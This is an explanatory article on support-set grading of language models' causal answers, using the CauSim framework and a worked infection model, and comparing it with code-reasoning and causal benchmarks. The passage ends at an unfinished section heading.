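# Grading a model's causal answers by whether they are possible: support-set scoring, its valid uses and its limits

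## Why do some causal questions have more than one possible answer?

Support-set grading is a method for marking answers to causal questions that have more than one possible answer. The examiner works out every answer that has a nonzero probability under a complete causal model of the system, and accepts any of them. *CauSim* (Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar, 2026) applies the method to large language models. In its framework, also named CauSim, language models write small causal simulators as computer programs. Running a program gives the correct answers to questions about it, and those answers are used to train and test other language models.

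A causal question can have more than one possible answer even for someone who knows every rule of the system. A doctor may understand exactly how a drug works and still be unable to say whether a particular patient would have recovered on it, because the answer depends on facts about the patient that nobody recorded.

### Equations, noise and interventions

A structural causal model is a set of equations that compute each variable from its causes and its own noise variable. A noise variable (or exogenous variable) is an input the model does not explain. It takes one random value per case, which then stays fixed. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) gives the example of a patient's DNA, which influences how well a treatment works although the prescribing doctor may never see it.

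The equations are deterministic, so anyone who knew all the noise values could compute everything else exactly. All of the model's uncertainty is therefore in the probabilities of those values. Balke and Pearl described structural models this way in *Counterfactuals and Policy Analysis in Structural Models* (1995, posted online in 2013).

An intervention, written do(X = x), sets a variable X to a value x from outside. It replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves all other equations unchanged. Setting a variable is different from observing it. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a hypothetical clinic whose doctors reserve one treatment for the oldest fifth of their patients. None of those patients recovers, so the treatment looks useless, but the bad record is due to their age. If the clinic gave the treatment to everybody, 40% would recover, more than with the alternative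 treatment.

The support of a probability distribution is the set of outcomes whose probability is above zero. For an ordinary die, it is the numbers one to six. Loading the die changes the probabilities but not the support, as long as every face can still come up.

### A small model of infection

An appendix to *CauSim* describes in plain English a medical model with four noise variables. Three each determine one visible fact about a patient. The fourth, the virulence of the strain, directly affects the outcome.

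| Noise variable | Values and probabilities | What it determines | Effect on the risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccination history | none 30%, partial 40%, full 30% | Vaccination status: naive, primed, boosted | +2, +1, 0 |
| Infection pressure | low 50%, moderate 35%, high 15% | Exposure: minimal, community, close contact | 0, +1, +2 |
| Genetic immunity | weak 25%, typical 50%, robust 25% | Innate immunity: low, normal, high | +2, +1, 0 |
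| Virulence of the strain | attenuated 20%, wildtype 65%, hypervirulent 15% | Shift of the finished score | −1 (never below 0), 0, +1 |

The points for vaccination, exposure and innate immunity add up to a risk score, which the virulence term shifts. A final score of 0 means no infection, 1 or 2 a mild one, 3 or 4 a moderate one, and 5 or more a severe one. Each noise variable enters only one equation and is independent of the others, so the problem in the invented clinic doesn't arise here. Patients who happen to be boosted have the same chances of each outcome as patients boosted by intervention.

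Suppose a question sets a patient's vaccination status, reveals nothing else, and asks how bad the infection will be. Exposure, innate immunity and virulence can each take three values, which makes 27 combinations. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a procedure that runs the equations once for each combination and adds up the probabilities of all the combinations that give the same outcome.

For a boosted patient, vaccination adds no points, so the score before the virulence shift is the points for exposure plus the points for immunity. That sum is 0 with probability 12.5%, 1 or 2 with probability 33.75% each, 3 with 16.25% and 4 with 3.75%. The patient escapes infection if the sum is 0 and the strain is not hypervirulent (12.5% × 85%, or about 10.6%), or if the sum is 1 and the strain is attenuated (33.75% × 20%, or about 6.8%), for a total of 17.4%. The other entries are calculated the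 same way. All of them are this reference's own calculations from the printed rules, rechecked over every combination. Two of the rows don't add up to exactly 100% because of rounding.

| Intervention | No infection | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| do(status = boosted) | 17.4% | 60.8% | 21.3% | 0.6% |
| do(status = primed) | 2.5% | 45.4% | 46.6% | 5.4% |
| do(status = naive) | 0% | 17.4% | 60.8% | 21.8% |

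The naive row is the boosted row moved one place to the right, with the two worst outcomes merged, because a naive patient has two extra points and the mild and moderate bands are each two points wide.

The support contains all four outcomes for boosted and primed patients. It contains only three for naive patients, because they start with at least 2 points and an attenuated strain removes only one. "No infection" for a naive patient is therefore the only impossible answer in the table. A severe infection in a boosted patient requires close contact, low innate immunity and a hypervirulent strain, which is one combination out of 27. The support includes this outcome as well as a mild infection, even though the mild infection is 108 times as likely.

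### Questions about what would have happened

A counterfactual question is about what would have happened in one observed case if something had been different. Park, Yang and Icard (2026), in *Counterfactual spaces*, use the example of a student who skipped a revision class and failed the exam. What is the probability that this student would have passed if somebody had forced them to attend? Because the question is about this student rather than students in general, the answer has to take the failed exam into account as evidence.

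The standard procedure has three steps, which the machine-learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) treats as the very definition of a counterfactual in a structural causal model:

1. Abduction: infer from the observations which noise values could have produced them.
2. Action: apply the intervention.
3. Prediction: run the altered equations with the noise values from the abduction step.

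The last step must reuse the same noise, so a patient who caught a hypervirulent strain in reality also catches it in the imagined case. Park and colleagues point out that the framework stipulates this sharing of noise between the two worlds, and they build a more general theory in which the worlds can have less in common. The test questions in *CauSim* follow the standard convention and include an instruction to the language model never to redraw the noise. An intervention question needs only action and prediction, and *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) describes its abduction step as empty.

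Abduction is the difficult step because it runs the equations backwards, from results to inputs. *Chaotic and complex dynamics expose the limits of counterfactual reasoning* notes that initially independent noise variables usually become dependent after an observation. In the infection model, for example, virulence is independent of exposure among naive patients in general. But if a naive patient has a moderate infection from a hypervirulent strain, exposure and innate immunity can have contributed at most one point in total, because otherwise the illness would have been severe.

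### Where the extra answers come from

In this framework, a question has several possible answers whenever more than one set of noise values fits the information in the question and those sets lead to different results. This can happen because the noise is random, because observation is incomplete, or because the equations map several noise values to the same outcome.

A question about a case that has not happened yet can have more than one possible answer because of random noise. Suppose a clinic will bring a future patient with community exposure and normal innate immunity to primed status. The patient's score before the virulence shift is 3. There is a 20% probability that the strain will be attenuated, which would make the infection mild. Either of the other strains would make it moderate. No medical record could show which outcome will occur, because the patient has not yet encountered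 the strain.

Incomplete observation is different because the facts exist but are missing from the question. For example, a question might ask how a naive patient's moderate infection would have gone had the patient been primed. If the record contains nothing else, 13 of the 27 combinations of exposure, immunity and virulence could have produced the illness. With one risk point fewer, six of them lead to a mild infection and seven to another moderate one. When the combinations are weighted by probability, the two answers are almost equally likely, at 50.3% and 49.7%. If the record also shows that exposure was minimal and innate immunity high, the patient's vaccination status accounts for the whole risk score of 2, and only a hypervirulent strain could have raised it to a moderate infection. Had the patient been primed, the final score would have been 2, so the only possible answer is a mild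 infection. Questions like this, whose support has exactly one member, are single-answer questions.

The difference between chance and missing information doesn't affect how answers are graded. Astorga and colleagues represent both as a set of noise values that remain feasible, and the more noise values a question leaves unstated, the larger the set of possible answers tends to be.

A fuller record does not always leave a single answer, though. Suppose the same naive patient with a moderate infection had community exposure and normal innate immunity, so that every visible variable is on record. The score before the virulence shift was 4, and both an attenuated strain (final score 3) and a wildtype strain (final score 4) give a moderate infection. These two noise values produce the same outcome, and no visible variable can distinguish them. If the patient had been primed, the infection would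 have been mild with the attenuated strain and moderate with the wildtype strain. Both answers are possible, with probabilities of 23.5% and 76.5% respectively.

The same difficulty arises in research on images, where the question might be what a person's brain scan would look like if their disease had progressed further. *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (2023) notes that the equation producing an image cannot in general be inverted, so one observed image leaves a distribution of counterfactual images. Vishnubhatla, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference*, illustrate the simplest case with a curve that reaches the observed value at two noise values, each of which leads to a different counterfactual. If every noise value gives a different outcome, abduction returns a single noise value and there is no ambiguity.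 In the infection model, the equations for vaccination status, exposure and innate immunity have this property, but the equation for the outcome does not.

Uncertainty about the noise doesn't always make the answer uncertain, however. If the same patient had been boosted instead of primed, the final score would have been 1 with the attenuated strain and 2 with the wildtype strain, and both scores mean a mild infection. Every naive patient with a moderate infection would have had a mild one if boosted, however little the record contains, because boosting would have lowered the score by two points, which is exactly one band. The number of possible answers therefore depends on the whole question and can't be inferred from the amount of missing information.

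### Why the model has to be part of the question

All of these answer sets depend on which structural causal model is assumed. Vishnubhatla and colleagues stress that two such models can match on all the observational data but give different answers to a counterfactual question, because the data do not determine which noise value goes with which outcome.

The infection model illustrates how two models can give different causal answers even when experiments can't tell them apart. Among patients with community exposure and normal innate immunity, 15% of naive patients fall severely ill and 85% moderately, while 20% of primed patients fall mildly ill and 80% moderately. In the printed model, severe illness in such a naive patient means a hypervirulent strain, and the same patient would have been moderately ill if primed. In a rival model, the noise values that produce severe illness in naive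 patients, which make up 15% of the total, could produce mild illness in primed ones. Another 5% of the noise would give moderate illness in naive patients and mild illness in primed ones, and the remaining 80% would give moderate illness in both. The rival model predicts the same percentages for both groups, so no trial comparing naive with primed patients could distinguish the two models. Yet if we ask how ill a severely ill naive patient would have been if primed, the only possible answer is "moderate" under the printed model and "mild" under the rival.

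Philosophers disagree about how far we can rely on such models. When a causal relation looks irreducibly random, Pearl's method moves the randomness out of the relation and into additional noise variables. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) notes that this presupposes that one of the resulting deterministic models is the true one. It also notes that, for someone with no view about which one is true, the probabilities of basic counterfactuals have no bounds.

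*CauSim* avoids the problem by including the complete causal model in the question, as program code or a description in words, so the language model under test does not have to infer how the noise enters. A question about a real patient is not guaranteed to include a complete causal model, and an examiner who writes down a set of possible answers is relying on the causal model used to derive them.

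### What an evaluator can accept

Once the model is settled, an evaluator must still decide how to handle a question that has several possible answers. The intervention that makes a patient primed shows why this decision matters.

The most lenient policy is to accept any possible answer. Every outcome listed for this question would then pass (moderate, mild, severe and no infection), although the last has a probability of only 2.5%.

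An evaluator could instead accept only the most likely answer, "moderate" (46.6%). Someone who reasoned correctly through the whole model and answered "mild" (45.4%) would then get the same mark as someone who made up an answer, because "mild" is about one percentage point less likely.

The evaluator could instead ask for a probability for each of the four outcomes and grade the answers with a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe. This keeps the information that the other policies discard. It also changes the task, because the respondent now has to weigh 27 combinations, whereas naming a possible outcome only requires finding one that works.

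Astorga and colleagues chose to accept any possible answer, while acknowledging that other formulations are available.

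## How does support-set grading work, step by step?

Astorga and colleagues score a response 1 if it belongs to the set of possible answers and 0 if it doesn't. Building the set takes more work than scoring a response. An appendix to their paper defines the set for four types of question, and each definition starts from the noise values that remain possible given the question.

### Which noise values remain possible

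A noise assignment, written u, gives a value to every noise variable in the causal model. A question can reveal some of these values and hide the rest. An assignment is compatible with the question if its probability is above zero and it agrees with every noise value that the question reveals. The symbol Ω stands for the set of compatible assignments:

Ω = {u : p(u) > 0, and u agrees with the revealed noise values}

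The infection model has four noise variables with three values each, so there are 81 assignments, all of them possible. If the question gives the vaccination history, 27 remain. If it also gives infection pressure and genetic immunity, only the strain's virulence is unknown, so Ω has three members.

Grading uses the probability p(u) only to exclude impossible assignments. Once an assignment is in Ω, grading treats it the same whether its probability is 65% or 15%.

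### Four types of question

Let v(u) be the list of visible values that the equations produce from the noise assignment u, and let v′(u) be the corresponding list after an intervention replaces one or more equations. The four support sets are as follows.

| Type | What the question gives | What the respondent supplies | Support set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Some or all noise values | The visible variables | {v(u) : u in Ω} |
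| Intervention | Some or all noise values, and an intervention | The visible variables after the intervention | {v′(u) : u in Ω} |
| Abduction | Observations, and possibly some noise values | The noise values | {u in Ω : v(u) agrees with the observations} |
| Counterfactual | Observations, an intervention, and possibly some noise values | The visible variables after the intervention | {v′(u) : u in the abduction set} |

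An example patient has no vaccination history, moderate infection pressure and typical genetic immunity. In the visible variables, the patient is naive, with community exposure and normal innate immunity. The patient's risk score before the virulence shift is 4, and the strain is unknown.

A deduction question asks what will happen if nobody intervenes. The infection will be moderate with an attenuated or wildtype strain and severe with a hypervirulent one. Ω has three members here, but the support set has two because two of the strains lead to the same result.

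An intervention question might ask what will happen if a clinic first brings this patient to boosted status. The score before the shift falls to 2. The infection will be mild if the strain is attenuated or wildtype (85%) and moderate if it is hypervirulent (15%), so the support set again has two members.

Abduction runs in the opposite direction, from results to noise. In the standard version, the respondent is given the value of every visible variable but none of the noise, and has to name a complete noise assignment that could have produced the record. The infection model can produce 53 complete records. Only one noise assignment fits each of 26 records, while two or three fit each of the other 27, always because the outcome doesn't show which strain the patient had. Astorga and colleagues call abduction the clearest case of a question with several valid answers.

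Answering a counterfactual question means running the altered equations on each member of the abduction set. The observations are not used again, so a patient who was moderately ill in reality may be only mildly ill in the imagined case. The language model's instructions include a warning not to enforce the observed facts after the intervention.

Except in abduction, an answer must list the values of all the visible variables. Astorga and colleagues found this necessary to reduce the effect of lucky guesses at the one variable of interest. Requiring a complete list also makes the rule stricter. All four outcomes are possible for a primed patient about whom nothing else is known (see the earlier table of interventions), so a response that named only an outcome would always pass. A complete answer also has to give the patient's exposure and innate immunity. Three levels of exposure, three of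 immunity and four outcomes make 36 combinations, of which only 18 are in the support set. For example, a primed patient can have a severe infection or minimal exposure, but not both, because a primed patient with minimal exposure reaches a score of 4 at most.

### The mark

For a question q with the support set A(q), the mark for an answer a is

r(a, q) = 1 if a is in A(q), and 0 otherwise.

If A(q) has one member, a response belongs to the set only if it equals that member. Support-set grading then gives the same mark as exact match, the usual comparison with a single reference answer. An evaluator can therefore use one grading program for a test that mixes questions with one answer and questions with several.

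The formula gives no partial credit, so one wrong variable in the list makes the whole answer wrong. A model also gets no extra credit for knowing that other answers are possible, because each response contains only one answer.

The causal model does contain the information for a finer mark, because it gives every answer a probability:

P(a) = the sum of p(u | q) over every compatible u that leads to a

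The rule depends only on whether P(a) is above zero. For the patient in the intervention example, P is 85% for a mild infection and 15% for a moderate one, so either answer earns the full mark. Astorga and colleagues want to study causal reasoning as people ordinarily practise it, and they describe learning these probabilities as a natural extension of their framework.

### How the verifier builds the set

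In the CauSim framework, a series of scripts turns each causal model into questions with stored answers. The procedure goes roughly like this:

1. The scripts run the causal model repeatedly, 2,000 times by default, and record which values each variable takes. These records become the lists of possible values.
2. They draw a value for every noise variable and compute the visible variables, which gives one complete factual case.
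3. They turn the case into a question by hiding some or all of the noise values. For an intervention or counterfactual question, they also choose one or more visible variables to set, if possible to values that differ from the factual ones. A counterfactual question reveals either all the visible facts of the case or only a small part of them.
4. They combine the possible values of the hidden noise variables in every way. An upper limit on the number of combinations excludes questions that hide too much.
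5. For abduction and counterfactual questions, they run the original equations on each combination and drop the ones that contradict the observations. In abduction, the remaining combinations are the accepted answers.
6. For the other types, they run the equations on the remaining combinations, with the intervention if there is one, and collect the different results.
7. They keep the question only if they have gone through every combination and found at least one answer. A second limit caps the size of the answer set. A question with one answer gets the label "deterministic", and a question with two or more gets the label "stochastic".
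8. They store the answer set with the question. The language model may reason before it answers, but its response must end with a JSON object, a structured list of named values, which the verifier then compares with the stored answers.

The limit on combinations matters because their number multiplies with each hidden variable. The infection model needs at most 81 runs, but a model with ten hidden noise variables of three values each would need 59,049. The paper's example of a small cancer network has five noise variables with 20 values each, so hiding one would require 20 runs and hiding all five would require 3.2 million.

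Without the requirement in step 7, the scripts could stop partway through the combinations, miss a possible answer and later mark it wrong. Avoiding this error also depends on the lists from step 1 being complete, and a rare value might never turn up in 2,000 runs. That risk is negligible in the infection model, where every noise value has a probability of at least 15%.

### A counterfactual question from start to finish

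Take again the naive patient with community exposure, normal innate immunity and a moderate infection. How ill would this patient have been if boosted?

The verifier starts with all 81 noise assignments. The patient's vaccination status, exposure and innate immunity rule out all but three, which differ only in the strain. The verifier runs the original equations on each, drops any that don't produce a moderate infection, and runs the altered equations on the rest. The table gives the final risk score and outcome in each case, and the result of a different intervention for comparison.

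| Strain | In reality (naive) | Fits the record? | If boosted | If primed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attenuated | 3, moderate | Yes | 1, mild | 2, mild |
| Wildtype | 4, moderate | Yes | 2, mild | 3, moderate |
| Hypervirulent | 5, severe | No | – | – |

The abduction set has two members, one with the attenuated strain and one with the wildtype strain. After the intervention, both give the same visible variables: boosted, community exposure, normal innate immunity, mild infection. The support set therefore has one member, and "mild" is the only outcome that receives credit.

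This question has only one possible answer, so the final comparison is an exact match, even though the verifier has to keep both strains during abduction. If the question asked which strain the patient had, the verifier would accept either one. It would also accept more than one answer if the intervention made the patient primed, as the last column of the table shows.

The observed illness also affects which outcomes are possible. In the intervention question about the same patient, where no illness had been observed yet, a moderate infection was possible too, but only with a hypervirulent strain. The record of a moderate infection while the patient was naive rules out that strain.

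The paper's main text lists the hidden noise values among the things a model must predict in a counterfactual question. The question about the boosted patient would then have two correct answers, a mild infection with an attenuated strain and one with a wildtype strain. However, the formal definition of the counterfactual support set contains only visible variables, and the paper's example of a counterfactual prompt asks only for those.

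### What the published scores test

Astorga and colleagues define the mark the same way for all four types of question. Their main text is equally general, describing a verifier that keeps the noise assignments that fit an observation and runs the altered program on them to get the counterfactual answers. But in the appendix with the formulas, they add that their main experiments focus on single-answer questions, and they name abduction as the type for which they use the support-set criterion.

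The example prompts fit this description. Both are labeled "deterministic" and tell the language model to return the unique output. The intervention prompt includes all five noise values, so the language model only has to run the program. The counterfactual prompt leaves out the noise, but its program has only one visible variable, which the intervention sets to "false". Eight of the ten possible noise values fit the observation, but none of them can affect the answer because it is already in the question.

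The main comparison of models uses two test sets of 6,000 questions each, half about interventions and half about counterfactuals. GPT-5 wrote the causal models as Python programs in three shapes: chains in which each variable causes the next, inverted stars in which several variables share one effect, and networks arranged in layers. Each shape has 20 program families, and each family has ten sizes, from one to ten visible variables. Each test set has five questions of each type per program. One set gives the variables meaningless names such as ZY, so that a model can't rely on general knowledge, and the other uses medical terms.

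Each score is the percentage of questions a model answered correctly in one attempt. Qwen is a family of openly available models, and 3B, 4B and 7B are their sizes in billions of parameters.

| Model | Nonsense variables | Medical variables |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B before causal training | 14.73% | 18.26% |
| Qwen2.5-3B after causal training | 39.18% | 31.07% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.48% | 28.90% |
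| Qwen3-4B | 25.83% | 39.59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44.73% | 60.88% |

The small model was trained only on programs with nonsense variables, which may explain why it scored close to GPT-5.5 on those but far below it on the medical ones. GPT-5.5 was already an older OpenAI model by December 2026, so its scores don't show what the best models can do now. Astorga and colleagues also caution that their comparison doesn't control for differences in model size, earlier training or test-time settings.

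These scores test the support-set rule very little, because simply comparing each response with a reference answer would give the same marks on a single-answer question. The questions seem to be hard mainly because the computation is long. In a separate test on nonsense programs, an untrained Qwen2.5-7B answered 88% of counterfactual questions correctly with one visible variable, 23% with five and 5% with ten. An answer is correct only if every variable in it is correct, so even a respondent with an independent 90% chance of getting each variable right would get a ten-variable answer right only 35% of the time.

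The counterfactual questions don't look harder than the others either, although they add an abduction step. GPT-5.5 scored 44.43% on them with nonsense variables and 60.41% with medical ones, compared with 45.03% and 61.34% on the intervention questions. This may be partly because the selection of questions leaves out every case where uncertainty about the noise would have made the answer uncertain.

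The abduction results are more relevant to the rule because abduction questions can have many correct noise assignments. These results appear in an appendix chart that covers all four question types. A direct test would use questions with the "stochastic" label, which the scripts can already produce.

### The same rule in tests of code reasoning

Researchers who test how well language models understand code had already adopted a similar rule. *CRUXEval* (Gu, Rozière and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of 800 short Python functions, each with an input and the output it produces. One task gives the input and asks for the output, and the other gives the output and asks for any input that would produce it.

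In one of the paper's examples, the function removes every "a" from the end of a string, then every "e" from the end of what is left. The required output is "xxxxaa", and the benchmark's own input is "xxxxaaee". GPT-4 answered "xxxxaae", which also produces the required output. The answer was therefore correct, although it would have failed an exact match with the benchmark's input.

Accepting every working input did not make input prediction clearly easier than output prediction. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4, the strongest model tested, got 67% of the input questions and 63% of the output questions right. With it, the figures were 75% and 81%. These scores date from early 2024 and are now of historical interest, but the benchmark remained in use. *CodeReasoner* (2025) still describes its backward task as predicting a plausible input. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State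 Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) extends only the forward task, to longer programs and their intermediate states, where exact match is enough.

CRUXEval checks an input by running the function on it once, so it doesn't need a list of accepted answers. In the example, that list would be infinite, because any string made of "xxxxaa", then at least one "e", then any number of "a"s would work. An abduction question about a causal model can be graded in the same way. The evaluator can check whether the proposed noise values are possible, then run the equations on them to see whether they reproduce the observations.

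A counterfactual answer is harder to check because it gives a result without the noise values that produced it. The evaluator must check whether at least one noise assignment compatible with the observations produces that result, so the CauSim scripts enumerate the assignments in advance. If the respondent also had to give the hidden noise values, the evaluator would need only two runs, one of the original equations to compare with the observations and one of the altered equations to compare with the answer.

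In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) extended the rule from testing to training. Their method has a single language model invent programming problems and learn by solving them. The model writes a program and an input, and a computer runs the program to get the output. In the task they call abduction, the model is then given only the program and the output and must find an input that produces that output. Any such input counts as correct, because different inputs can give the same output. Responses grew longer during training on this task than on the others, as the model learned to try one input after another until the output matched.

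Zhao and colleagues excluded programs with random behaviour to keep their verifier simple, but noted that such programs would be worth including in future. Their filter runs each program twice and rejects it if the outputs differ. This check is approximate, because a program that returns the result of a fair coin toss would pass half the time.

Astorga and colleagues cite *Absolute Zero* as an inspiration. They can include randomness because a structural causal model confines it to the noise variables, and the verifier can go through the possible values of those variables one by one.

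CRUXEval loses no information by accepting both "xxxxaaee" and "xxxxaae", because its programming tasks don't assign probabilities to inputs. A causal model does assign probabilities to its noise variables, and support-set grading ignores them. In the infection model, for example, it ignores that a wildtype strain is more than three times as likely as an attenuated one.

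## Why not ask the model for probabilities instead?

Asking the model for a probability for each possible answer keeps information that support-set grading ignores. Astorga and colleagues give two reasons for avoiding probabilities: working them out mixes causal reasoning with mathematics, and people don't usually answer a causal question by giving a probability for every outcome. The first reason has weakened as language models have become better at calculating. The second plausibly describes how people talk, but it doesn't show that they ignore probabilities.

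### Causal reasoning and arithmetic

The concern about arithmetic predates *CauSim* and was raised earlier about CLadder, a benchmark that Jin and colleagues released in 2023. According to *RE-IMAGINE* (2025), each CLadder question starts from a causal graph of yes/no variables. A program computes the answer from the probabilities in the graph, and a template turns the problem into ordinary language. The language model reads a description of the graph and some of the probabilities, then answers yes or no.

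An invented example shows which skills such a question requires. In a hospital, 60% of patients are young and 40% are old. With a treatment, 90% of the young patients and 50% of the old patients recover. Without it, 80% of the young and 30% of the old recover. Doctors give the treatment to 20% of the young patients and 80% of the old patients. Does the treatment raise the chance of recovery?

The causal step is to notice that age affects both who gets the treatment and who recovers. The comparison therefore has to be made within each age group and weighted by the group's share of all patients:

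60% × (90% − 80%) + 40% × (50% − 30%) = 14 percentage points

Someone who misses this step compares all treated patients (60.9% recover) with all untreated ones (72.9%) and concludes that the treatment does harm. Someone else might set up the sum correctly but multiply wrongly. If the evaluator asks for the size of the effect, both get no credit, and the evaluator can't tell from the mark which skill failed. With a yes/no question, small errors matter less, because 13 or 15 points would still mean "yes", but someone who guesses is right half the time.

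Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Struggle to Balance Reasoning and World Knowledge in Causal Narrative Understanding*, write that CLadder's probability calculations may conflate failures of causal reasoning with failures of arithmetic. They make this criticism in their review of earlier work and don't test it, but their own experiments are relevant because they contain no arithmetic. They generated about 2,500 short stories from known chains of causes and asked language models whether one event in a story caused another. GPT-4o did well when the story told the events in causal order and much worse when it told them in reverse. Graduate students recovered the right order from over 98% of a sample of 150 stories. At least some causal failures of that generation of models were therefore not failures of arithmetic.

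Chen, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Evaluation of Language Models*, tested 28 models on a benchmark called CaLM, which includes questions with a number as the answer. They sorted those questions into three levels. For the average effect of a treatment X on an outcome Y, the levels are:

| Level | Situation | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | X does not affect Y | 0 |
| 2 | X affects Y and no adjustment is necessary | P(Y given X = 1) − P(Y given X = 0) |
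| 3 | A third variable Z affects both X and Y | The same difference within each value of Z, weighted by P(Z) and added up |

The hospital question is at level 3. GPT-4 still answered more than 30% of the level 2 questions correctly, but the accuracy of the five best models fell almost to zero at level 3. Level 3 adds both a causal step and a longer calculation, so the drop could come from either.

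Chen and colleagues also found that models, including GPT-4, often answered 0.1234, the example number in the prompt. A model might copy the example because it can't do the calculation or because it can't identify what to calculate, and the evaluator can't tell which.

### Models that calculate well

The CaLM results come from models from 2023 and earlier, and scores on CLadder have since risen steeply. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, generated 9,866 new questions with CLadder's program and found that current reasoning models regularly get over 90% right.

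But those scores are weak evidence of either skill. A respondent can answer many questions about average treatment effects by comparing only the first two probabilities in the text, even if the question lists seven. A random forest, a simple statistical classifier, reached 87% after training on superficial features of the questions. When Clarke and colleagues deleted all the probabilities from the questions, the language models still scored 11 to 21 percentage points above chance. Clarke and colleagues suspect that CLadder questions were in the models' training data, but could not check this.

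*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), a newer test, gives better evidence. It has language models investigate hidden causal models with 10 to 30 variables. In ACED-Query, one part of the test, a language model has four turns, in which it can request samples of the system as it normally runs or under an intervention. In some versions it can also analyse the samples with Python code. Fifty yes/no questions, such as whether one variable affects another, serve as a basic check. Nine of the 17 language models got at least 96% of these right in at least one version of the test, while simple rules for choosing data, with no language model, scored 51% to 56%.

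On the harder questions, which ask for lists of causes or effects and for decisions, using code raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 64% to 77% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 80% to 61%. The researchers' explanation for the drop is that writing and running code can use up the few turns available. The best models can handle the statistics behind a well-specified causal question, but ACED-Query doesn't ask for probabilities, so the results don't show how accurately the models would state them.

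The calculations in *CauSim* can be much simpler than these because the question includes the complete causal model. In the counterfactual prompt described earlier, eight noise values fit the observation. Three have a probability of 15% each and the other five have 5% each, for a total of 70%. Given the observation, the probability of each value is therefore 15/70 (21.4%) or 5/70 (7.1%). A model that has already found all eight values only has to add up their probabilities and divide each one by the total.

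Astorga and colleagues' mathematical argument also doesn't rule out asking for probabilities. They use it to explain why their noise variables take a limited number of separate values instead of varying continuously. With continuous noise, a model would have to infer a probability density from the observations, carry it through the equations and integrate it, and the verifier could no longer simply check whether two values are equal. Separate values avoid these problems even if the evaluator asks for probabilities, which then require only multiplication, addition and division.

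Arithmetic can still be a problem for small models and for long answers. The small model that Astorga and colleagues train got fewer than one in five questions right before training, so requiring exact probabilities might leave very few correct answers to learn from. Long answers can require many probabilities. A primed patient in the infection model has 18 possible complete answers, each with its own probability, and larger models of this kind can have far more. An evaluator can keep the list short by asking only about the outcome, which takes four values.

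Letting the language model run code would spare it the arithmetic, but also much of the reasoning the question is meant to test. The causal model in the prompt is often already a program, so a language model that can execute it can try every combination of noise values and read off both the possible answers and their probabilities. An evaluator who wants to test reasoning could instead ask for the calculation and compute the result separately.

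The naive patient in the earlier example had community exposure, normal innate immunity and a moderate infection. Only two strains fit that record, so the probability that the infection would have been mild if the patient had been primed is the probability of the attenuated strain divided by the combined probability of the two: 20 / (20 + 65), or 23.5%. A respondent who forgets to use the observed illness as evidence also counts the hypervirulent strain and answers 20 / 100, or 20%.

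This respondent has made a causal mistake that is visible only in the probability. Mild and moderate infections are the two possible answers with or without the evidence, so support-set grading would give full credit for either. Leaving out the numbers removes some arithmetic errors from the score, but here it also hides an error in abduction.

### Uncertainty about the world

A model can calculate well and still judge poorly how much it knows. In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) asked language models to estimate 178 statistics drawn from real data on health, salaries and company finance. One was the average weight of American adults with diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. The models had to give a probability distribution for each statistic, so the researchers could assess both the estimate and the model's confidence in it.

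For comparison, the researchers estimated each statistic from a few randomly chosen records. The table gives the share of statistics for which OpenAI's o4-mini came closer to the truth than that estimate did.

| Data | Against 5 records | Against 30 records |
|---|---|---|
| Salaries | 37.0% | 8.7% |
| Company finance | 50.8% | 50.8% |
| Health | 74.3% | 37.8% |

Across the models, a probability estimate was about as informative as five records, and confidence was only weakly related to accuracy. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

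The results are a reason for caution when asking a model about a real patient, where nobody can supply the true probabilities. We can infer little from them about questions like those in *CauSim*. Someone estimating the weight of diabetic adults has to rely on memory and judge how reliable it is, whereas the infection model specifies that 20% of strains are attenuated.

The four benchmarks differ in what they supply and what they ask for:

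| Benchmark | What the language model gets | What it has to return |
|---|---|---|
| CLadder | A causal graph and some probabilities | Yes or no |
| CaLM (mathematical questions) | A causal graph and some probabilities | A number |
| ACED-Query (basic check) | Samples from a hidden causal model | Yes or no |
| OpenEstimate | A description of a real statistic | A probability distribution |

None of them supplies a complete causal model and asks for the probability of each possible answer. Doing so would directly test whether arithmetic still obscures causal reasoning. *CauSim* could add this test with little extra work, since its scripts already go through all the noise values.

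### Do people think in possibilities?

Astorga and colleagues cite no research for their claim about how people answer causal questions, but some psychologists describe causal thinking in terms of possibilities.

*Naive Causality* (Goldvarg and Johnson-Laird, 2001) proposed that people understand a causal statement as a set of possibilities. On this account, "A causes B" allows both to happen, neither to happen, or B to happen without A, and excludes only A without B. *Causal Reasoning with Mental Models* (Khemlani, Barbey and Johnson-Laird, 2014) defended the theory and distinguished causing from enabling, with no probability in either meaning. If A enables B, then B may follow A but doesn't have to. In the infection model, close contact enables a severe infection in a boosted patient, who will usually have a milder one.

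This is close to the idea of a support set, which also separates what can happen from what can't. But it is a theory of what causal statements mean, and someone can understand "close contact can lead to severe illness" as a statement about possibilities and still know roughly how rare severe illness is.

Researchers who study children also treat possibility as a separate concept. In *The Acquisition of Modal Concepts* (2020), Leahy and Carey discuss when children begin to represent something as merely possible. In a well-known task, an experimenter drops an object into a forked tube with two exits, and the child tries to catch it. Two-year-olds often cover only one exit, while most four-year-olds cover both. Leahy and Carey suggest that younger children imagine one outcome and treat it as the one that will happen.

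The task shows that keeping two possibilities in mind is itself an achievement. It doesn't show whether children or adults are sensitive to probabilities, because covering both exits is the best strategy even if the object comes out of one more often.

### Graded judgments

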